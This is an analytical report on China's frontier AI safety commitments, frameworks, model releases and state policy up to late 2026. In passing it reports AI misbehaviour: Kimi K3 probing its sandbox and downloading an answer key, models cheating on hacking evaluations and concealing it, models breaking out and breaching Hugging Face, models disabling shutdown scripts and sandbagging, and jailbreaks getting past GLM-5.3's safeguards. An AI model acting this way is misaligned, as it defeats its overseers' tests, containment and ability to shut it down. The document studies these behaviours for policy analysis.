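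The research is good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists define the technical problems in much the same way. It is weak evidence of restraint, because studying a danger doesn't give researchers the power to stop a release. Even if Yang's group at Peking University shows that a method of supervision fails, Alibaba can still release its next model. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, so it could hold those back. The commercial developers rarely publish even test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that they did so for 31 of 857 releases.

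Safety researchers inside the companies are closer to the decision but don't appear to have much more say in it. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leads want their senior people working on capabilities, and that companies widely regard slowing the development cycle as too costly.

The law also gives these researchers little support. Ding summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. She said that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If she is right, safety depends heavily on whether an engineer who finds something alarming shortly before a launch can get the launch delayed.

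## What Chinese developers have promised and what they do

Three Chinese companies have promised in writing to hold back any model they cannot make safe. Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. The seventeen other signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### The promises of 2024

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main terms of the Seoul text. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agree to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable and what they will do if a model reaches it. They also agree to publish a safety framework, a written plan that ties measured dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. If no safeguard can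 keep the risk below the intolerable level, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last promise is a full commitment to restraint, and the Beijing AI Principles contain nothing close to it. But each company sets its own threshold, so a company that sets a high one may never have to stop.

The second promise has more Chinese signatories but requires less of them. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry. According to Zhang and colleagues, they pledged to assess models before release, to keep testing them throughout their life (including with red teams), and to have a process for fixing vulnerabilities. None of these terms sets a threshold or requires a company to publish its results or to stop. A company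 that found its model dangerous would have to take "timely measures for remediation", but it could release the model in the meantime.

Part of the Alliance pledge also restates an existing legal requirement for a security assessment before launch. The China Media Project adds that regulators had been preparing detailed standards for these assessments since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed. A company that tests its models for forbidden content can therefore claim, with some justification, that it is keeping its pledge.

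The Alliance updated the text in July 2025, and five more companies signed the new version. Its signatories also promised to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which the Alliance did not define. A separate set of commitments on AI agents has 13 Chinese signatories, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

### From the AI-45° Law to a red line

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for other developers. It is the most detailed Chinese plan for deciding when to stop, but no company has to follow it.

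Under Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law, a model that falls below the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability is more capable than it is safe. The law is hard to apply because nobody has a way to measure safety and capability on the same scale.

The framework therefore replaces the diagonal with two lines for each kind of danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer must not accept. The lines divide models into three zones:

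| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Releases it normally and keeps monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthens safeguards and controls who can use it |
| Red | Over the red line | Suspends development, release or both |

The laboratory has tested models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The developer considers a model's ability, who might misuse it and where it will run, so a test score that is acceptable for a locked-down research system can be unacceptable for a public one.

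Suppose a company wants to assess the biological risk of a planned general-purpose model. Before training, it predicts the model's capabilities using scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance. After training, it runs two tests that the framework recommends. WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench tests practical research skills. If the scores stay under the yellow line, the company can release the model and watch how people use it.

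If the scores pass the yellow line, the company can no longer treat the model as routine. The scores don't prove that an amateur could make a pathogen with the model's help, since answering questions is easier than growing a virus. The company might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type, or limit advanced biology to verified laboratories, and then test again with people trying to get round these measures. The red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". If the company concludes that the model would still do this with the safeguards in place, it must suspend the project.

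The yellow zone is a problem for companies that publish their weights, because a company can control who uses a model only while it runs the model on its own servers. A careful open-weight developer would have to treat a yellow result as a reason to keep the weights private, unless it could build the protection into the weights.

When the laboratory first applied the framework to recent frontier models in 2025, all of them fell in the green and yellow zones. In 2026 it added 17 more complex hacking scenarios to its tests. It also found that false material in only 1–5% of a model's training data could make the model dishonest about unrelated subjects. This may be the more worrying result for an ordinary developer, because a training set can easily contain that much bad data by accident.

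Nobody can make a company use the framework. Paul Triolo, writing in Asia Society's collection on the 2026 World AI Conference, considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but he finds little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. The laboratory also develops its own models, so those companies might hesitate to give a competitor early access voluntarily.

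### What the companies have published

When the count cited by Zhang and colleagues was made, eight of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they had promised. These were all three Chinese signatories and five others. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

Zhipu has since disclosed more than the other two, but it has not published a framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a set of company ratings from that December, noted that Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI had joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in sharing more about how they assess risk. The reviewers also criticized the whole industry. They thought that Meta's framework set the trigger for safeguards too high, that xAI's did not specify what would happen after a breach, and that outside reviews of any company's models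 were far from independent.

Test results are also scarce. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek's unpublished tests reportedly covered self-replication and cyber offence. Alibaba has been more open about its methods and, according to Concordia AI, published a report in 2025 on its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening.

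TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new unit that ranks alongside the company's model laboratory and its Chinese version of TikTok, and is led by a former TikTok executive. Although its name includes safety, nearly all the work TechNode lists is finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality. The alignment team that ByteDance began hiring in October looks like a better sign of interest in severe risks.

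Visitors to Chinese laboratories tend to report that developers don't write frameworks for catastrophic risks because Chinese law doesn't require them. Alvin Wang Graylin, also writing for Asia Society, found that developers generally treat safety as a legal requirement and already consider the rules a burden.

The law also complicates comparisons with Western companies. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice also calls for one. An American company that publishes its framework today may be obeying the law, just as a Chinese company is when it screens for political content. It is fairer to compare what companies did before these rules, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks voluntarily and no Chinese company did. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities,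 want regulators in Beijing to make frameworks compulsory.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer publishes nothing. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and Western models for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. It gives each model a risk index in each area, which rises with the model's dangerous abilities and falls as its safeguards improve. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a lower risk index than a less capable model with weak ones.

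*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an earlier report from the platform, found that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen in all four areas over the preceding year, by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest model at each point, so most models' indices may not have risen. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose sharply early on and then fell, so at least some Chinese developers seem to have improved their safeguards.

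In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That fits Graylin's impression that loss of control is largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. In August, Concordia reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than a month earlier, so some of the increase may come from new tests. But the models released that summer were also much better at hacking, and two Chinese companies responded by changing how they release models.

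### Two releases that Chinese companies held back or weakened

In mid-August 2026, Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the scores behind this decision. On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for Zhipu's previous model and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored higher than every other model.

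Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 by rewarding it for finding weaknesses in software. During that training, the model's ability to exploit them also more than doubled, which the company had not intended. A developer that plans its safeguards around the abilities it meant to create can be unprepared for the others.

In a post that TraeAI quotes, Zhipu wrote that the model's abilities could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks", so selected security partners would evaluate it first. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia researcher who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

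Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. The requirement may protect Zhipu from large cloud companies, but it does nothing to stop hackers, who are unlikely to comply with the licence.

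The delay was real restraint, but Zhipu gave up little by waiting. It was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and its own servers, and for two weeks it had no competition from anyone else running the model. The delay also gave Zhipu's partners time to look for problems. Zhipu has not made clear whether they found any, or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion. The comparison also partly reflects the difference between open and closed models. Zhipu had described three protections: screening risky requests,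 monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights, so someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves can leave out the other two.

Moonshot tried a different approach in October. It removed cyber-related material from the data and practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the model would be worse at hacking from the start. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Moonshot gave up part of a skill that customers pay for, which is more than Zhipu did. But the weakened model still scored about nine-tenths as high as the other version and outperformed its predecessor.

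This kind of safeguard suits open-weight models better than a filter because it stays with the model when people download it. Someone with the right data could still teach the model what Moonshot left out, but that takes more skill and money than switching off a filter.

Moonshot may also have been anticipating the law. A week before the announcement, the government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have filtered its data before the draft came out, but regulators had been discussing export limits with other developers since July. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is acting on a shared norm or because it expects regulation.

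### Kimi K3 and the failures of that summer

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, had been in the news for escaping a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Frontier Security, an American research firm, was using the sandbox to test the model's defensive skills. The Next Web (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the sandbox connected to the internet. Kimi K3 probed its surroundings, found the connection, downloaded the test's answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub and read it.

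"Escape" overstates what the model did, because the way out was already open. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the model did not try to breach other companies' websites. It also reports that Frontier ran the test itself with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so neither the institute nor Moonshot controlled the set-up. Frontier's researchers still thought the test showed that the model lacked guardrails. Their concern is reasonable, because a model that looks for a way out whenever a task is hard will sometimes find one with real consequences.

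Western models do the same, and in one case did far worse. The UK institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested tried to cheat on some of its hacking evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The models often did not admit this when asked afterwards. The OpenAI models that broke out that month went on to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running.

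Western companies have also withdrawn promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited what Zhang and colleagues call collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone falls behind and may not make anyone safer. Anthropic had written the industry's first safety framework and tried to make voluntary restraint work, so its reversal damages that idea more than MiniMax's failure to publish a framework does.

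Still, the leading American companies have held back their most dangerous models for longer than Zhipu did. At first, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding "critical" hacking abilities that it could not control, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. They also profit from keeping models closed, so they lose less by holding them back than would a company that has built its reputation on giving models away.

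### What company leaders say about risk

Chinese executives talk about danger less often than their American counterparts, and some think their models are not yet good enough to be dangerous. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes most of China's leading AI chips, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him as saying Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he accepted the need for balance.

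At least in hacking, China is months behind, not the many years that would justify Xu's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model in June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A company that waits until it feels the risk would have very little time to prepare.

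Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has expressed a less relaxed view. Thorbecke notes that he co-authored a DeepSeek paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". He is writing as an engineer about a technical fault that his company wants to fix, and the paper doesn't commit DeepSeek to withholding anything.

Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define general AI as "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. People who define it this way will worry more about AI being an unreliable worker than about it taking over. Several developers also told him that if the US really cared about safety, it would let them buy more chips, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. That is probably true of some tests. But laboratories can publish safety frameworks without more chips, and DeepSeek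 can publish the results of tests it has already run.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces more capable AI. Evidence of it in China is easier to find than public statements about it from Chinese executives. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. For example, Zhipu needed more training environments for GLM-5.3 than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. For some tasks the agents also wrote the reward signals that determine what the model learns, and a separate AI agent graded the work.

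Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red line against systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. GLM-5.3 doesn't cross that line, since people at Zhipu designed the process and decided to run it. But AI now does some of the work that the line was meant to reserve for people, and Zhipu does not appear to have explained publicly how much more AI could do before the company would stop.

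### Open weights

Chinese companies' habit of publishing their best models is the hardest case for any norm of restraint, because people argue both for and against publishing on safety grounds.

Supporters of open models point out that defenders need powerful tools as much as attackers do. Moonshot argues that open models let many more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital with a ten-year-old database, for example, is unlikely to be on an American company's list of trusted partners. Asia Society's collection reports that after the breach at Hugging Face, an American closed model refused to help with the defence, and GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, did the work instead. A closed model's safeguards often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, since both ask how to break a piece of software.

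By 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Nathan Lambert, the American researcher who toured Chinese laboratories (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence for his view, but five or six weeks is a short time, and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used.

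The argument against open release is that it is permanent. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers, it can quickly add a filter or switch the model off. It can do neither once it has published the weights, so it has to foresee every serious danger before release. Zhipu did not foresee how good GLM-5.3 would become at writing exploits. It noticed in time to test the model for two weeks, but other abilities may be discovered only after thousands of people have experimented with a model.

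Attackers and defenders also get an open model on the same day. An attacker only has to find one weakness, while a defender must also write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. Giving defenders early access offsets this disadvantage, especially if the access lasts longer. Two weeks is short for organisations that take months to update their software.

How dangerous open models are depends on the model, and the answer changed within weeks in 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, came out in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. In 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack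 on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Those results supported people who thought the alarm was exaggerated. A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the exploit benchmark where Kimi K3 had scored 32%. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 built by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

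Chinese experts are divided over open release, though less sharply than Americans. Writing in *Science*, a group of legal and technical scholars, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, praised China's rules for creating an environment friendly to openness. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the other signatories of the London statement want developers to delay risky open releases. The Concordia researcher who commented on GLM-5.3 took a middle position, welcoming the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open release. Almost no prominent Chinese experts seem to want to end open release altogether.

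Many Chinese developers have practical reasons to keep their models open. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, where their main attraction is cheap, adaptable open models. Tech Policy Press adds that open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may improve the country's reputation. Laboratory heads told Graylin in July that the government had not pressed them to close their models, even as the press was reporting that officials were considering limits on exports. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* predicts a compromise in which the rules for a model would depend on its risk.

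Until such rules exist, the hacking ability of openly available models depends on what the least careful developer releases. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems, and a hacker needs only one of them. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If all seven adopted this rule, open models would always stay somewhat behind the best closed ones, and defenders with access to the closed models could use that time to fix their software. But the limit would not be fixed, because each time OpenAI or Anthropic builds a model that is better at hacking, the rule allows Moonshot to release a better one too.

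## How scientists' concerns reach the Chinese state

Moonshot's limit on hacking ability applies only to Moonshot, and only the state could impose one on every Chinese developer. Scientists who want the state to act work mostly through official channels. They sit on advisory committees, give lectures to leaders, draft laws and technical standards, and run associations that officials support.

### Advisers, lecturers and legal drafters

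Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, is unusually well placed to raise scientists' concerns with the government. He chaired the expert committee that wrote in 2021 that AI must always be under human control. Singer and colleagues report that he also led the drafting of a 2024 paper, published by several Chinese institutions, that described AI safety as a global public good. Posts like his give scholars access to officials, but outsiders rarely learn what the scholars recommended or whether officials listened.

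The Politburo, the Party's two dozen top leaders, is the most senior audience a Chinese scientist can have. In April 2025 it held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject, and Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and told officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

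The warning may not have come from Zheng. The Party does not publish these lectures, and the summary gives the views of Xi Jinping, the Party leader, instead of the lecturer's. Zheng is also not one of the scientists known for talking about extinction. The session shows that China's leaders wanted a scientist's account of AI, but not that the worried scientists had persuaded them.

Company founders also have access to senior leaders. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. At the time, Xi was emphasising fast adoption of AI and self-sufficiency in the technology behind it.

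Some scientists also reach officials through the Party's newspapers. In January 2026, People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng Yi and the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei. Its editors are very unlikely to print a view that the leadership considers unacceptable, though they print many views that never become policy.

Legal scholars could have the most effect, because a law would bind companies. In early 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, outlined ten changes for the next version of its model AI law. One would require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against crises that a loss of control might cause. A second group, centered on the China University of Political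 Science and Law, published similar ideas, and the two groups increasingly share members, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

The government hasn't committed to passing such a law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Such research can take years. The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and the national legislature's later plans were vaguer.

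### CnAISDA, China's answer to the AI safety institutes

The scientists' most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its history begins in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. At BAAI's conference the following June, several Chinese panellists liked the idea of a Chinese institute.

Several candidates then competed to become China's national institute. Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national one. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the Chinese equivalent. CnAISDA eventually brought the leading candidates together in a network, so nobody had to choose between them.

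It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. The member institutions include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, all of which already worked on AI risks. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may argue for development against the members who care most about safety.

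Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the network's public champion, although its website does not mention her. She announced in Paris and in the South China Morning Post that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. In the Post article, she also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, arguing that although they may be easier to misuse, their openness helps people find problems.

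Yao brings scientific prestige. Xi has publicly praised his work in a letter, which probably makes it easier for him to be blunt. Speaking about future AI at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue connects the network to the State Council, and Fu knows how to present it to foreign governments.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found that it also advises the government but, unlike the British and American institutes, does not test models. Some of its members do, but they started before it existed. In June 2025 it seemed to have no budget, researchers or dedicated staff of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and has had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English at the time. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before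 "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The proposals CnAISDA presented in Paris also differ between the two languages, and the English version goes further. In the English text, scientists and governments would agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This is close to what Yao and his Western colleagues proposed in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese text also includes red lines and existential risks, but it mentions only early warning about such systems, not thresholds.

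CnAISDA has shown little public activity since then, and its leaders have been more active through their own institutions. In early 2026, Xue's institute and Fu's centre at Tsinghua joined Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups in hosting a workshop alongside the Munich Security Conference on how governments could manage a crisis caused by advanced AI. The workshop was useful, but the two Tsinghua centres could have co-hosted it without CnAISDA.

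The network's leaders do not always speak for China abroad, either. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The two from China were Song Haitao, who works on industrial AI and technical standards, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Wang has signed a declaration urging countries to cooperate on AI risks, but neither man is as closely associated with concern about extreme risks as Yao or Zeng. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the appointments may not reflect Beijing's preferences.

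### The standards committee

Technical standards are a slower but more reliable way to influence policy. The main body for AI safety standards is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the Cyberspace Administration. Its experts first publish a framework that lists risks and possible responses. TC260 then plans the standards needed to implement it, and specialists write them one by one. Regulators can make companies comply with the finished standards.

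The process can be quick. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a draft plan of standards four months later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that by October 2025 some of those standards were already in effect, namely rules for labelling AI-generated content, a long-standing concern of the Chinese state. A risk included in the framework will not necessarily get a standard, and standards for the risks that worry Yao and Zeng have been slower to come.

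In March 2026, TC260 gave AI safety its own working group, WG9, and made Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory the chair. Before that, a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing did most of this work. Zhou is a scientist whose laboratory tests AI for deception and self-replication. His four vice-chairs come from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national computer emergency team, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, and CAICT. Most of these bodies deal with hacking and crime.

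At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. The priorities that TC260 published a few days later were more ordinary:

- grading AI applications by their security risk
- measuring how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI imitates a person
- the safety of AI agents
- guardrails
- protecting data and personal information

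Work on agents and guardrails could reduce the risk of losing control. None of the six priorities is about that risk by name.

### Loss of control in three versions of the framework

TC260 has revised its framework every September, and its treatment of loss of control has become more concrete each time.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it might happen | At some point in the future | After a sudden leap in AI's intelligence | Early signs have already appeared |
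| What AI might do | Acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power | Acquire resources, copy itself, seek power | Deceive testers, hide abilities, refuse commands, break out of tests |
| Guiding principle | None on loss of control | Prevent loss of control | Prevent loss of control, especially of agents |
| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

In its 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, TC260 treated a future AI competing with people for control as a remote possibility that nobody could rule out. Most of the framework's measures were ordinary engineering, such as secure software development and better data. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this first version as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

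In Version 2.0, TC260 called for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also called on developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. Alibaba, Huawei and several universities and laboratories contributed to this version.

Researchers then helped explain the framework to officials and companies. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a commentary for the Cyberspace Administration's website, calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". China Daily reports that he described the framework's aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.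 The regulator's decision to publish such an interpretation is significant, although both men had some reason to make the framework sound important.

TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, it warns about recursive self-improvement, saying that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it.

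TC260 also now treats some dangers as present rather than future. It still lists escape from human control among AI's possible wider effects on society, but its section on faults in today's models now includes deceiving testers and refusing commands. It gives three examples from industry reports: some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, others deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and others broke out of a test environment into real systems, as OpenAI's models had done two months earlier. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust, as Yao and his co-authors argued in *Science*.

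In the same document, TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. It wants regulators to let companies try out new applications under supervision and to tolerate mistakes in them. It proposes to study guidelines on catastrophic risk that everyone could agree on. A company could conclude from this that it should be careful with its agents but does not need to slow down.

None of the three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework is law. When version 3.0 came out, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained on state television, in 央视新闻's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can still judge companies against it. He also thought that following it would earn companies more trust from customers. Regulators' judgment is probably the stronger incentive. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting, and the same agency decides whether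 a company may launch its model.

Chinese regulators have started to write more specific rules for AI agents. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and undoing an agent's improper behaviour. They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. "Operational loss of control" covers an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that resists its operators, and regulators probably have the first kind in mind more often.

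### The World Internet Conference report

The Cyberspace Administration also organises the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on governing the internet. In November 2026 the conference's AI committee published a report by a programme that Zeng leads with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The report is the sequel to theirs of the year before, and its contributors are a good sample of the people who connect Chinese science, business and government. They include Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yang Yaodong, along with staff of CAICT, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax.

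Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, sort the risks into five areas:

- misuse and crime
- the reliability of information
- critical systems
- people's thinking and the structure of society
- catastrophic and existential risks

They consider the first three the most pressing because these have already done considerable harm. The fourth builds up slowly, for example through effects on jobs and education. The last area covers loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They think people don't yet understand what would trigger a catastrophe in this area, so it needs "forward-looking assessment".

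This is much milder than Zeng's warnings about superintelligence, as one would expect from a report with dozens of contributors from companies and state bodies. The 2025 report included international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. The 2026 report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to take over a system or shut it down. Developers in China would still have to change their current practice a lot to do all this.

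The report also uses 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026 to review how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most have institutions in place but are weak at testing models, checking compliance and holding anyone accountable. In each of three areas, fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) have fairly stable arrangements. These areas are reporting incidents and near misses, controlling how developers deploy risky systems, and governing open-source models and their supply chains.

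The 2025 report states that its review is not a ranking and that the report does not represent the position of any country or institution, so its influence on policy is hard to judge. It went further on frontier risk than the conference's earlier publications, but Concordia AI found that official summaries of that year's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

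### Between an intelligence explosion and a medium-to-low priority

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Officials read the journal to learn how the leadership thinks. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article also warns that during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Scientists such as Yao had been making this argument for years before it appeared in *Qiushi*.

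But the warning is one sentence in a long essay, and it follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. 青原 advises drawing safety red lines while leaving companies room to experiment, and recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it delays cooperation on the danger that the essay describes as a threat to human survival.

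Xi had already spoken about control that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where, according to MIRI, he said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI has a reason to collect such remarks because it campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, but The Straits Times also reports that he said AI should always remain under human control. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control addressed a narrower concern, describing the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent. China had recently held a workshop on that subject with the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

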